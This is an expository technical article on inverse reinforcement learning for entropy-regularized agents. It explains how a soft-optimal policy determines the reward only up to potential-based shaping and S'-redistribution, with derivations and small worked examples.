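# Recovering Rewards from Entropy-Regularized Optimal Policies up to Potential Shaping

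## Background: rewards, entropy bonuses and soft-optimal policies

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward, the quantity it is trying to maximize, from its behavior. The agent might be a driver, a physician choosing treatments, a worker choosing between jobs or a trained robot. In one common model, the agent maximizes its reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. Real observers have limited data, but perfect knowledge of how this agent behaves in each situation would determine its reward except for an arbitrary function of the state. That function enters the reward in one particular way, known as potential-based shaping. This result assumes that the observer also knows how the environment works, how heavily the agent discounts the future and how much weight it puts on the bonus.

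Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem of recovering rewards from behavior to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether optimal control of a system reveals the coefficients of the quadratic cost behind it. Economists took up similar questions in the 1970s to infer utility functions from choices. Cao and colleagues also explain that any reward that fits an agent's behavior is enough to imitate the agent where it already operates, but an observer might want the actual reward to predict how the agent would respond to a change. Two rewards can lead to the same behavior in the old environment and different behavior in a new one. Economists know this point from the Lucas critique of econometric policy evaluation.

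### The decision problem

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of sequential choice. In its simplest form it has finitely many states s and finitely many actions a. When the agent takes action a in state s, it collects a reward f(s,a), and the environment moves to a new state s' with probability T(s'|s,a). These probabilities depend on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less, so that the total over a whole trajectory is

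f(s₀,a₀) + γf(s₁,a₁) + γ²f(s₂,a₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10.

A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for a policy that maximizes the expected total reward. In IRL, the observer knows the policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor, and looks for the reward f.

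### Rewards behind an ordinary optimal policy

Without an entropy bonus, this inverse problem is ill-posed, as Stuart Russell observed in 1998, because many reward functions are consistent with the same optimal policy. For example, if every action in every state gives the same reward, all policies have the same total reward, so every policy is optimal, including the observed one.

Ruling out constant rewards does little to identify the agent's true reward. Suppose the agent always takes the action a*(s) in state s. A reward of 1 for a*(s) and 0 for any other action makes that behavior optimal, whatever the agent's true reward is. Cao and colleagues let the reward for a*(s) be any positive number, different in each state, but this can fail because an agent would give up a reward of 0.01 in one state to reach another where it gets 100. The construction works in every MDP if the reward for a*(s)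 is the same in every state.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized the full set of rewards that fit a given optimal policy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition for a reward R that depends on the state alone. Write P_a for the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, and P_π for the matrix under the policy. Then π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

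(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every component.

The factor (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the expected total reward from each state when the agent follows π. The inequality therefore requires the next state under π to be worth at least as much, on average, as the next state after taking a instead. R = 0 always satisfies it, and if R does, so does any positive multiple of R. Ng and Russell called the existence of so many solutions degeneracy. As a heuristic, they used linear programming to choose, among the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as far as possible from the alternatives.

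Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh point out that the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four states differ only in zero point and units, so they lead to the same optimal behavior in every environment. They call this representational ambiguity. The more serious kind, which they call experimental, arises when two rewards lead to the same behavior in the observed environment but different behavior in another.

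The conditions are inequalities because an ordinary optimal agent's choices reveal little about how much it values each action. If it always picks a over b, an observer can conclude that a is worth at least as much to it as b, but not how much more. A randomizing agent whose probabilities depend on the difference in value would reveal much more.

### The entropy bonus

Entropy measures how random a choice is. For a probability distribution q over actions it is

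H(q) = −Σ_a q_a log q_a,

which is 0 when one action has all the probability and log|A| when all |A| actions are equally likely. An entropy-regularized agent maximizes the expected discounted sum of f(s,a) + λH(π(·|s)), where the temperature λ > 0 sets the weight on the bonus. Researchers in reinforcement learning have several reasons for adding such a term. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, used it to train simulated robots that explore better and keep several ways of doing a task in their repertoire. Econometricians arrive at the same choice probabilities by a separate route, from random shocks to the agent's payoffs.

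The form of the optimal policy comes out of a problem with a single state. Let action a pay x_a, and let the agent choose q to maximize

Σ_a q_a x_a + λH(q), subject to Σ_a q_a = 1.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, solves this for λ = 1 with a Lagrange multiplier η for the constraint, and the general case is no harder. Setting the derivative with respect to q_a to zero gives

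x_a − λ log q_a − λ − η = 0.

Solving for q_a makes it proportional to exp(x_a/λ), since the remaining terms are the same for all actions. The probabilities have to sum to one, so

q_a = exp(x_a/λ) / Σ_b exp(x_b/λ).

This is the softmax rule. It is the only maximizer because the objective is strictly concave in q. Substituting it into the objective gives the maximum value, λ log Σ_a exp(x_a/λ), called the "log-sum-exp" of the payoffs.

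Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with rewards 1 and 0. At λ = 1 it picks the better action with probability 0.73 and achieves a value of 1.31, which exceeds the larger reward because the value includes the entropy bonus. The probability rises to 0.88 at λ = 0.5 and falls to 0.55 at λ = 5. As λ goes to 0, the probability approaches 1 and the log-sum-exp approaches the ordinary maximum. For any λ, the log-sum-exp lies between the largest reward and the largest reward plus λ log|A|.

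In a full MDP an action's payoff includes what it leads to. Let V(s) be the best achievable total of rewards and entropy bonuses from state s onward, and Q(s,a) the best achievable total after taking a first, leaving out the bonus for the current choice. The agent then faces the one-state problem in every state, with Q(s,a) in place of x_a:

Q(s,a) = f(s,a) + γE[V(s')],

V(s) = λ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/λ).

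Together these two lines are the soft Bellman equation; V is the soft value function and Q the soft action value. The expectation runs over the next state s', drawn from T(·|s,a). Substituting V for the log-sum-exp in the softmax rule puts the policy in a compact form:

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ).

This is the soft-optimal policy. Because V includes the bonuses from all later states, a soft-optimal agent steers toward states where it can act randomly without losing much reward. Haarnoja and colleagues stress that this distinguishes it from an agent that adds noise to each decision separately.

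The soft Bellman equation has exactly one solution. Haarnoja et al. and Kang both prove this by treating the equation as an update rule. If two guesses for Q differ by at most ε everywhere, their log-sum-exps also differ by at most ε, because adding ε to every entry adds exactly ε to the result. Averaging over next states cannot increase the difference, and multiplying by γ reduces it to at most γε. Repeated updates therefore converge to the same Q from any starting guess, and that Q determines a single policy.

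An exponential is never zero, so the agent takes every action with positive probability in every state. Without the entropy bonus, every policy is optimal for a constant reward, but with it only the uniform policy is, because Q is the same for all actions. The scale of the reward also matters. Doubling f at a fixed temperature has the same effect on behavior as halving λ, so the agent acts less randomly, whereas an ordinary optimal agent would act as before.

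Most useful to an observer, the probabilities measure the gaps. Dividing the formula for one action by the formula for another makes V cancel:

λ log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b).

An observer who knows that λ = 1 and sees the agent choose a 73% of the time and b 27% of the time can infer that the Q-value of a is about 1 higher than that of b. Q is the sum of the immediate reward and the value of the states that follow, so the observer can't tell from these frequencies how much of the difference comes from each.

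### Potential-based shaping

Potential-based shaping describes exactly how rewards can be moved between the present and the future without changing behavior. The idea comes from the practice of adding extra rewards to speed up training, which can go badly wrong. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a 1998 report by Randløv and Alstrøm on teaching a simulated agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 meters in radius around its starting point, collecting the reward on each lap.

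Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found the form of extra reward that avoids this. Choose any function Φ of the state, the potential, and add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s'. For a reward written as f(s,a), only the average over next states matters, and the shaped reward is

f̃(s,a) = f(s,a) + γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s).

The additions cancel along any path. Over n steps they sum to

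Σ_{t=0}^{n−1} γ^t(γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)) = γⁿΦ(s_n) − Φ(s₀),

since each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except at the two ends. As n grows, γⁿΦ(s_n) goes to zero, and what remains is −Φ(s₀). Every infinite trajectory from s₀ has its total shifted by the same amount, whatever the agent does, so the ranking of policies stays as it was. A round trip earns nothing extra. Give a home state potential 0 and an away state potential 10, with γ = 0.9. Leaving home brings in 9, and returning one step later costs 10, which discounts to 9.

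The same holds with an entropy bonus, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show directly from the soft Bellman equation. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides of its first line, then add and subtract γE[Φ(s')] on the right:

Q(s,a) − Φ(s) = f̃(s,a) + γE[V(s') − Φ(s')].

Subtracting the same number from every action's value subtracts that number from their log-sum-exp, so V(s') − Φ(s') is the log-sum-exp of the shifted values Q(s',a') − Φ(s'). Thus Q − Φ satisfies the soft Bellman equation for the reward f̃. The solution is unique, so Q − Φ is the soft action value under f̃, and V − Φ is the soft value function. Subtracting Φ(s) from both Q and V leaves Q − V unchanged, so the policy is also unchanged.

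Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the MDP, any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or multiplication by a positive number can lead to suboptimal policies. That qualification matters a good deal for IRL, where the observer usually studies one particular environment. Consider a single state with three actions whose rewards are 2, 1 and 0. Changing the rewards to 2, 0 and 1 is neither shaping nor rescaling, yet an ordinary optimal agent takes the first action either way. A soft-optimal agent with λ = 1 chooses the actions with probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 under the first set of rewards, and the last two probabilities swap under the second. Cao and colleagues proved in general that, in a fixed environment, only shaping leaves a soft-optimal agent's policy unchanged.

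### Identification and estimation

Results of this kind concern identification, meaning what an observer could deduce about the reward if they knew the policy, the transition probabilities, γ and λ exactly. Estimation is the task of learning those quantities, or the reward itself, from a limited record of behavior. Cao and colleagues separate the two by considering a very long record. The fraction of visits to state s on which the agent takes action a converges to π(a|s), and a similar count recovers T(s'|s,a). This works as long as the agent can get from any state to any other, and it relies on the entropy bonus, because a deterministic agent would never try most actions. Skalse and colleagues call a reward partially identifiable when several candidates fit equally well even with infinite data.

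The gap formula uses the logarithm of an action's probability, which is very sensitive to estimation error when the probability is small. If the agent takes an action once in a thousand visits on average, an observer has a 37% chance of not seeing it in a thousand visits. The probability estimated from counts is then zero, which makes the action's estimated value minus infinity. More data fixes this problem but doesn't reduce the ambiguity from shaping. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that shaping leaves the likelihood of the observed actions unchanged, so a method that searches for the best-fitting reward finds a family of rewards that fit equally well. Its estimator, like the one in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025), therefore needs an extra condition to pick one of them.

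## Inverting the soft Bellman equation

An exact formula describes the rewards that fit a soft-optimal agent's behavior equally well. We usually use the soft Bellman equation to derive a policy from a reward, but to get this formula we start with the policy, choose a value for each state, and solve for the reward. Cao and colleagues state the result as the first theorem of their paper. They assume the observer knows the states, actions, transition probabilities, γ, λ and the policy, but not the reward.

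Take any policy π with full support, meaning that it gives every action a positive probability in every state, and any function v of the state. According to the theorem, exactly one reward has π as its soft-optimal policy and v as its soft value function:

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')].

The term λ log π(a|s) comes from the agent's behavior and is larger for actions that the agent takes more often. The term v(s) is the same for all actions in s, so it doesn't affect which one the agent chooses. The last term accounts for future value, since a smaller immediate reward is enough to explain how often the agent takes an action if that action leads to valuable states.

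A reward is compatible with π if π is soft-optimal for it. The theorem is that every compatible reward comes from some v and every v produces a compatible reward.

### Every compatible reward has this form

Suppose π is soft-optimal for a reward f, with soft value function V and soft action value Q. The softmax rule is π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ). Taking logarithms and multiplying by λ gives

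λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

This step needs full support, because the logarithm of zero is not a finite number. It also needs a known λ, which converts log-probabilities into units of reward. Next, replace Q(s,a) with its definition, f(s,a) + γE[V(s')], and move everything except f to the other side:

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')].

This is the theorem's formula with v = V. An observer can evaluate the last term for a proposed V only if they know γ and the transition probabilities. The equation also shows that a policy and a soft value function together determine the reward uniquely. Cao and colleagues omit this half from their printed proof, since it only rearranges their expression for the optimal policy. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* includes it in full.

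The rearrangement works because the equation holds for every action separately, whereas an ordinary optimal agent's V(s) equals Q(s,a) only for its best actions. *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues, 2017) bases a training algorithm on this property. To find a policy for a given reward, the algorithm adjusts estimates of V and π to reduce the difference between the two sides of the equation along recorded sequences of actions. In IRL, the observer has the policy and solves the same equation for the reward.

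Full support is not an extra restriction on a soft-optimal agent with finite rewards. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* gives a lower bound on the probabilities: if the soft action values in a state differ by at most Γ, every action there has probability at least

1 / (1 + (|A| − 1) exp(Γ/λ)).

With two actions, λ = 1 and Γ = 5, this is about 0.0067, or one choice in 150. If a policy never takes some action, no finite reward makes that policy soft-optimal.

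### Every choice of v works

For the other half of the theorem, choose any v and define f by the formula. The task is to show that an agent with this reward has soft value function v and policy π. Try V = v in the soft Bellman equation. The action values become

Q(s,a) = f(s,a) + γE[v(s')] = λ log π(a|s) + v(s).

The two expectations cancel, provided that the observer built f with the agent's own discount factor and transition probabilities. The log-sum-exp of these action values is

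λ log Σ_a exp(log π(a|s) + v(s)/λ) = v(s) + λ log Σ_a π(a|s) = v(s),

because the probabilities sum to one. So v solves the soft Bellman equation for f. Since γ is below 1, that equation has only one solution, and v must be the agent's soft value function. The softmax rule then gives exp((Q(s,a) − v(s))/λ) = π(a|s), as required.

This step relies mainly on the soft Bellman equation having only one solution. That follows from the contraction argument, the earlier proof that each update of the equation brings any two guesses closer together. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) credits Bloem and Bambos (2014) with this argument for updates of V and adapts it to updates of Q. Nachum and colleagues used the argument to prove that if a policy and a value function satisfy λ log π(a|s) = f(s,a) + γE[V(s')] − V(s) for all states and actions,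 then both are optimal. The formula for f makes that equation true by construction, so this half of the theorem follows from their result, which appeared four years before Cao and colleagues applied it to unknown rewards.

Cao and colleagues prove it differently. Instead of trying V = v, they start from the agent's actual soft value function V under f and show that it can't differ from v. Substituting the formula for f into the soft Bellman equation gives

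V(s) = v(s) + λ log Σ_a π(a|s) exp(γE[V(s') − v(s')]/λ).

Write g(s) = (V(s) − v(s))/λ for the scaled gap between the two functions. Then

exp(g(s)) = Σ_a π(a|s) exp(γE[g(s')]).

Jensen's inequality, in the form needed here, states that the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. Apply it in a state where g is smallest. The right-hand side is at least the exponential of γ times an average of g, and no average of g is below its minimum. Hence

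min g ≥ γ min g.

Since γ is below 1, min g cannot be negative. In a state where g is largest, we can use Jensen's inequality to move the exponential inside the expectation over s', which bounds the right-hand side by exp(γ max g). Hence max g ≤ γ max g, so max g cannot be positive. The gap is therefore zero in every state.

Jensen's inequality turns out to be dispensable. Each E[g(s')] lies between min g and max g, so the right-hand side is an average of numbers between exp(γ min g) and exp(γ max g). It follows directly that

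γ min g ≤ g(s) ≤ γ max g

in every state, which gives both conclusions at once. This is the contraction argument applied to the particular pair V and v. The general version does a little more, because it also proves that a solution exists and gives a procedure for finding it, whereas Cao and colleagues take the existence of V from the theory of dynamic programming.

Because π and v were arbitrary, every policy with full support is soft-optimal for some reward. Even if an agent drew its action probabilities from a random number generator, infinitely many rewards would fit them exactly. A single policy in a single environment therefore can't refute the assumption that the agent is soft-optimal.

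The policy doesn't determine λ or γ either, since the theorem holds for every λ > 0 and 0 ≤ γ < 1. Assuming twice the true λ doubles all the compatible rewards. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, therefore set λ to 1 and measure rewards in the resulting units. A wrong γ is a more serious error because it changes how v enters the formula, which produces a different set of rewards rather than a rescaled one. Van der Laan et al. treat γ as known because inferring it from choices takes further assumptions or other information.

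### The difference between two compatible rewards

Let f₁ and f₂ be compatible with the same policy, and let v₁ and v₂ be their soft value functions. Subtracting one formula from the other removes the logarithms:

f₁(s,a) − f₂(s,a) = v₁(s) − v₂(s) − γE[v₁(s') − v₂(s')].

With Φ = v₂ − v₁ this becomes

f₁(s,a) = f₂(s,a) + γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s),

which is potential-based shaping. The logarithms cancel only if both rewards use the same λ, and the remaining terms combine into a single potential only if both use the same γ and transition probabilities. Shaping also leaves a soft-optimal policy unchanged, so starting from any one compatible reward and adding every possible shaping term produces all the others. In the more general state and action spaces of *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward can also vary on events that have probability zero under the policy.

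Different choices of v always give different rewards. Let m be the largest absolute difference between v₁ and v₂. In a state where the difference is this large, the discounted average difference over next states can offset at most γm, so f₁ and f₂ differ by at least (1 − γ)m for every action there. This bound is weak when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.99, raising v by 100 in every state raises every reward by only 1, so nearly equal rewards can have very different soft value functions.

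The simplest compatible reward comes from v = 0 and is just λ log π(a|s). Van der Laan and colleagues call it a pseudo-reward, because an analyst can use it in place of the unknown one for some purposes. Its expected value in state s is −λH(π(·|s)), which the entropy bonus exactly offsets, so the soft value is zero everywhere. Its relation to the agent's true reward f is

λ log π(a|s) = f(s,a) + γE[V(s')] − V(s).

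So the pseudo-reward is the true reward shaped with the agent's soft value function as the potential. It contains neither γ nor the transition probabilities, and π is soft-optimal for it whatever their values, but the observer needs both to find the other compatible rewards.

Setting v(s) = c in every state gives the same rewards as v = 0, plus a constant (1 − γ)c. The policy is then a softmax of the immediate rewards alone, π(a|s) ∝ exp(f(s,a)/λ), as it would be for an agent that ignores later rewards. Cao and colleagues observe that many methods of maximum-entropy IRL, which fit a reward by assuming that trajectories with higher total reward are exponentially more likely, tacitly make this assumption with λ = 1. The observed policy cannot rule it out, because v can be any function of the state. But if the agent does care about later rewards, the recovered reward generally mixes an action's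 immediate reward with the value of the states it leads to.

### Counting the unknowns

Cao and colleagues also explain the result by counting. A reward has |S||A| entries, one for each combination of state and action. In each state the action probabilities sum to one, so they supply |A| − 1 independent numbers, for example the log-ratios log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) of every other action a to some fixed action b. Over all states that makes |S|(|A| − 1) known quantities, which leaves

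|S||A| − |S|(|A| − 1) = |S|

numbers undetermined. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, likewise count |S| remaining degrees of freedom. With 100 states and 5 actions, the reward has 500 entries, the policy supplies 400 numbers, and 100 stay free. Giving the agent more actions reduces the undetermined share, which is 1/|A|, but not the number.

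Counting alone would not prove the theorem. The log-ratios depend nonlinearly on the reward, because V is a log-sum-exp of quantities that include V itself, and a nonlinear system can have more or fewer solutions than a count suggests. The formula removes this difficulty by changing coordinates from the |S||A| entries of f to the log-ratios and the |S| values of v. Rewards correspond one-to-one with these new coordinates. The policy fixes all the log-ratios and places no restriction on v, so an observer who also knew the agent's soft value in every state could recover the reward exactly.

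### A two-state example

An agent moves between two states, A and B. In each state it can stay or switch, and the moves are deterministic. Let λ = 1 and γ = 0.5. An observer finds that the agent stays with probability 0.8 in A and 0.5 in B, but does not know the four rewards. The policy determines two log-ratios, log(0.8/0.2) = 1.386 in A and log(0.5/0.5) = 0 in B, and leaves v(A) and v(B) free.

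With v = 0 in both states, the rewards are the logarithms of the probabilities. With v(A) = 2 and v(B) = 0, the reward for staying in A is −0.223 + 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.777, and the reward for switching from A to B is −1.609 + 2 − 0.5 × 0 = 0.391. The same calculation gives the other entries:

| Reward for | v(A) = 0, v(B) = 0 | v(A) = 2, v(B) = 0 | v(A) = 4, v(B) = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in A | −0.223 | 0.777 | 1.777 |
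| Switching from A to B | −1.609 | 0.391 | 2.391 |
| Staying in B | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| Switching from B to A | −0.693 | −1.693 | −2.693 |

Solving forward confirms that the rewards in the middle column produce the observed behavior. We start from V(A) = V(B) = 0 and apply the soft Bellman equation repeatedly. The first four estimates of V(A) are 0, 1.30, 1.68 and 1.85, and those of V(B) are 0, −0.38, −0.27 and −0.15. The largest error relative to the predicted solution, V(A) = 2 and V(B) = 0, falls from 2 to 0.70, 0.32 and 0.15. Because γ = 0.5, this error at least halves each round, so it is below 0.002 after ten rounds.

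At the solution, the action values in A are 0.777 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.777 for staying and 0.391 for switching. Their exponentials are 5.911 and 1.478, which sum to 7.389. The logarithm of 7.389 is 2, which matches V(A), and the agent stays with probability 5.911/7.389 = 0.8. In B, staying has action value −0.693, and switching has −1.693 + 0.5 × 2 = −0.693. Each exponential is 0.5, so V(B) = log 1 = 0 and the agent stays half the time.

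Different rewards can explain the same even split in B. Under the rewards in the left-hand column, both states have the same value and both actions give the same reward. Under those in the middle column, A has a higher value than B, but the reward for switching is 1 lower than for staying, which exactly offsets the discounted benefit of reaching A.

The policy doesn't even determine which action has the higher immediate reward. The agent stays in A four times as often as it leaves, but when v(A) = 4, the reward for leaving (2.391) is higher than the reward for staying (1.777). The agent usually stays because A is so valuable. This reversal occurs whenever v(A) − v(B) is greater than 2.773, which is the log-ratio 1.386 divided by γ.

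### What all compatible rewards agree on

Van der Laan and colleagues prove that the difference in expected discounted reward between any two policies is the same for every compatible reward function, as long as the comparison uses the original transition probabilities and discount factor. Shaping shifts every policy's total by the same amount, so the observer can compare policies that the agent never followed.

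In the two-state example, leaving out entropy bonuses, the total reward under the left-hand column is −0.446 for staying in A forever and −2.303 for switching to B and staying there. The corresponding totals are 1.554 and −0.303 in the middle column, and 3.554 and 1.697 in the right-hand column. Staying in A is better by about 1.86 in all three columns.

Nachum and colleagues derive a related identity for finite sequences of actions by adding up the one-step equation. When moves are deterministic, a path from s₀ to s_n satisfies

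Σ_{t=0}^{n−1} γ^t f(s_t,a_t) = λ Σ_{t=0}^{n−1} γ^t log π(a_t|s_t) + v(s₀) − γⁿv(s_n).

Two paths of equal length with the same start and end have the same v terms, so their difference in reward depends only on the policy, λ and γ. For instance, staying in A twice earns 1.621 more than switching to B and back under all three sets of rewards.

Van der Laan and colleagues show that the rewards also lead to the same predictions of how the agent would act if it lost some of its options, as when a physician can no longer prescribe a treatment. If the agent could no longer leave B, the rewards in the left-hand and middle columns both imply that it would stay in A with probability 0.88 instead of 0.80. The predictions generally differ if the discount factor or the transition probabilities change.

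## Which rewards count as equivalent

Two rewards are equivalent to an observer if they have the same soft-optimal policy. For rewards of the form f(s,a), this happens exactly when they differ by a shaping term, γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s). That term depends on the transition probabilities, so two rewards can be equivalent in one environment and not in another. If the reward can also depend on the next state, as in the original work on shaping, there is a second source of ambiguity.

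### Rewards that depend on the next state

Write R(s,a,s') for the reward when action a takes the agent from s to s'. Suppose a commuter can take a bus that arrives on time with probability 0.75 and late with probability 0.25. Here are three possible sets of rewards for the trip:

| Reward for arriving on time | Reward for arriving late | Average reward for taking the bus |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −8 | 1 |
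| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 4 | 1 |

The commuter decides before knowing whether the bus will be late, so only the average reward affects the action value, Q(s,a) = E[R(s,a,s') + γV(s')]. If all other rewards stay the same, the three sets of rewards produce the same behavior, even though the first penalizes lateness and the third rewards it.

Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S'-redistribution. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ differ by S'-redistribution if

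E[R₁(s,a,s')] = E[R₂(s,a,s')] for every state s and action a.

In the bus example, raising the reward for punctuality by 1 requires lowering the reward for lateness by 3, because lateness is a third as likely as punctuality. The reward for a transition that never happens can change by any amount.

In a fixed environment, replacing R(s,a,s') with its average f(s,a) doesn't change behavior, so Cao and colleagues work with f(s,a) and note that the longer form adds no generality. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) keeps the longer form because the average depends on the transition probabilities. If the bus were late half the time, for example, the three averages would be −2, 1 and 2.

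### The full set of equivalent rewards

Skalse and colleagues proved that two rewards have the same soft-optimal policy exactly when they differ by a combination of potential-based shaping and S'-redistribution (Theorem C.4 in their paper, Theorem 46 in Skalse and Abate). They proved the same for Boltzmann-rational agents, which apply the softmax rule to ordinary optimal action values (Theorems C.3 and 45, respectively). Such an agent chooses randomly but values each action as if it would act optimally from then on.

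The proof for Boltzmann-rational agents uses the advantage function, Q(s,a) − V(s), and the same argument works for soft-optimal ones. A soft-optimal agent's advantage function is λ log π(a|s), so an observer who knows λ can compute it from the policy and vice versa. Suppose R₁ and R₂ lead to the same policy. Then

Q₁(s,a) − V₁(s) = Q₂(s,a) − V₂(s).

Now shape R₁ with the potential Φ = V₁ − V₂. Shaping lowers every action value in state s by Φ(s), so the new action values are

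Q₁(s,a) − V₁(s) + V₂(s) = Q₂(s,a).

The shaped reward therefore has the same soft action values as R₂. These values determine the average reward, since the soft Bellman equation rearranges to

E[R(s,a,s')] = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')],

and V is the log-sum-exp of Q. The shaped reward and R₂ thus have the same average for every state and action, which means that they differ only by S'-redistribution. In the other direction, redistribution leaves Q and V as they were, and shaping lowers both by the same amount, so neither changes the advantage function or the policy.

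For a Boltzmann-rational agent, Q and V are the ordinary optimal values, and the best action in each state has an advantage of zero. The policy therefore determines the whole advantage function, which is λ log(π(a|s)/max_b π(b|s)). The rest of the proof is the same as for an entropy-regularized agent. An observer must still distinguish the two kinds of agent, because the same policy implies different advantage functions for each and, in general, different sets of compatible rewards.

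Skalse and Abate also count the dimensions of S'-redistribution and shaping. S'-redistribution has |S||A|(|S| − 1) dimensions, because for each state and action the |S| rewards can vary as long as their average stays the same. Shaping has |S| dimensions. The two don't overlap, because redistribution leaves the value of every policy unchanged, whereas shaping lowers the value of state s by Φ(s). A change that is both must therefore have Φ = 0 everywhere. With 100 states and 5 actions, R has 50,000 entries, so redistribution accounts for 49,500 dimensions and shaping for 100. The remaining 400 match the number of independent action probabilities in the policy.

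### Whether shaping describes every compatible reward

Cao and colleagues write in Remark 3 that shaping potentials do not describe all the rewards that correspond to a given policy when the transition dynamics are fixed. This seems to contradict both their own theorem, in which any two compatible rewards differ by a shaping term, and the later theorems, but the form of the reward explains the discrepancy.

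The remark uses Ng, Harada and Russell's definition of shaping, which adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to rewards R(s,a,s'). It is correct for such rewards because shaping alone does not include S'-redistribution. For example, no potential turns the first row of the bus table into the second without changing any other reward. The remark is also correct for ordinary optimal agents, whose policies are consistent with many more rewards. It would be wrong for soft-optimal agents with rewards f(s,a) if shaping means adding the average, γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s).

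Taking the average is a redistribution. Suppose the commuter's reward for taking the bus is 1 whether or not it is late, and γ = 0.9. Shape this reward with a potential of 10 for being late and 0 for every other state. The reward for arriving on time is still 1, but the reward for arriving late becomes 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. The shaped reward now depends on the next state, so it no longer has the form f(s,a). Replacing both rewards with their average, 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 3.25, restores that form. The formula f(s,a) + γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) gives the same value.

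Skalse and Abate note in an appendix that if rewards must keep the form f(s,a), S'-redistribution alone can't change them, and shaping alone works only with constant potentials. Combining the two allows any potential, because redistribution can average out the dependence on the next state. In an earlier paper, Skalse and colleagues consider the two changes separately and conclude that redistribution has no effect on rewards f(s,a) and that most environments permit only some potentials. Read alone, that passage understates the ambiguity, since all |S| values of the potential remain free. The problem doesn't arise in deterministic environments, where the state and action determine the next state.

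### Constant potentials and terminal states

A potential with the same value k in every state adds the constant −(1 − γ)k to every reward. An observer therefore cannot tell from the policy whether an agent's rewards are positive or negative overall, unless the environment has terminal states.

A terminal state is one that the agent never leaves and where its reward is always zero. Skalse and colleagues require the potential to be zero there. Otherwise, shaping would add −(1 − γ)Φ(s) to the reward for staying there, making that reward nonzero. Each terminal state thus removes one of the potential's |S| free values.

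This also rules out nonzero constant potentials, so adding a constant to the rewards before the end can change behavior. Consider an agent in a room that can either wait or leave at each step, where leaving ends the episode and there are no rewards or entropy bonuses afterwards. Let γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. If both actions have a reward of 0, the soft value of being in the room solves

V = log(exp(0.9V) + 1),

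which gives V ≈ 1.80, and the agent leaves with probability 0.165 at each step. If both actions have a reward of 1 instead, V rises to about 10 and the probability of leaving falls to about 1 in 8,000. The agent now has a reason to prolong the episode. An observer who knows which states are terminal can use this behavior to tell the two rewards apart.

### What the policy determines

In an environment without terminal states, perfect knowledge of a soft-optimal policy, together with λ, γ and the transition probabilities, settles some questions about the reward and leaves others open:

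| Quantity | Does the policy determine it? |
|---|---|
| Ranking of all policies by expected total reward | Yes |
| Advantage of each action, under any specified policy | Yes |
| Difference in immediate reward between two actions in the same state | Only if both lead to the same next states with the same probabilities |
| Difference in immediate reward between two states | No |
| Soft value V and soft action value Q | No; any function of the state can be added to both |
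| Difference in reward between two next states after the same action | No |
| Difference in total reward between two infinite trajectories from the same state | Only if moves are deterministic |

The ranking of policies is the most useful of these for someone who wants to improve on the agent's behavior. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by shaping, S'-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. The soft-optimal policy determines slightly more than the ranking, because a known λ also fixes the scale. An ordinary optimal policy determines less, because two rewards can have the same optimal actions in every state and still rank the other policies differently, except in an environment with one state and two actions.

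An observer can also use the ranking to work out what the agent would do without the entropy bonus. In the earlier two-state example, the agent usually stays in A but chooses evenly in B. Under all three sets of rewards, an agent that ignored entropy would always stay in A and always switch from B to A. For that agent, switching from B has an advantage of 0.235 over staying in each case. The soft-optimal agent is indifferent in B because it gets a larger entropy bonus there than in A, which makes up for the lower reward. A soft-optimal agent's most frequent action therefore may not be the best one for reward alone, unlike a Boltzmann-rational agent's, which always is.

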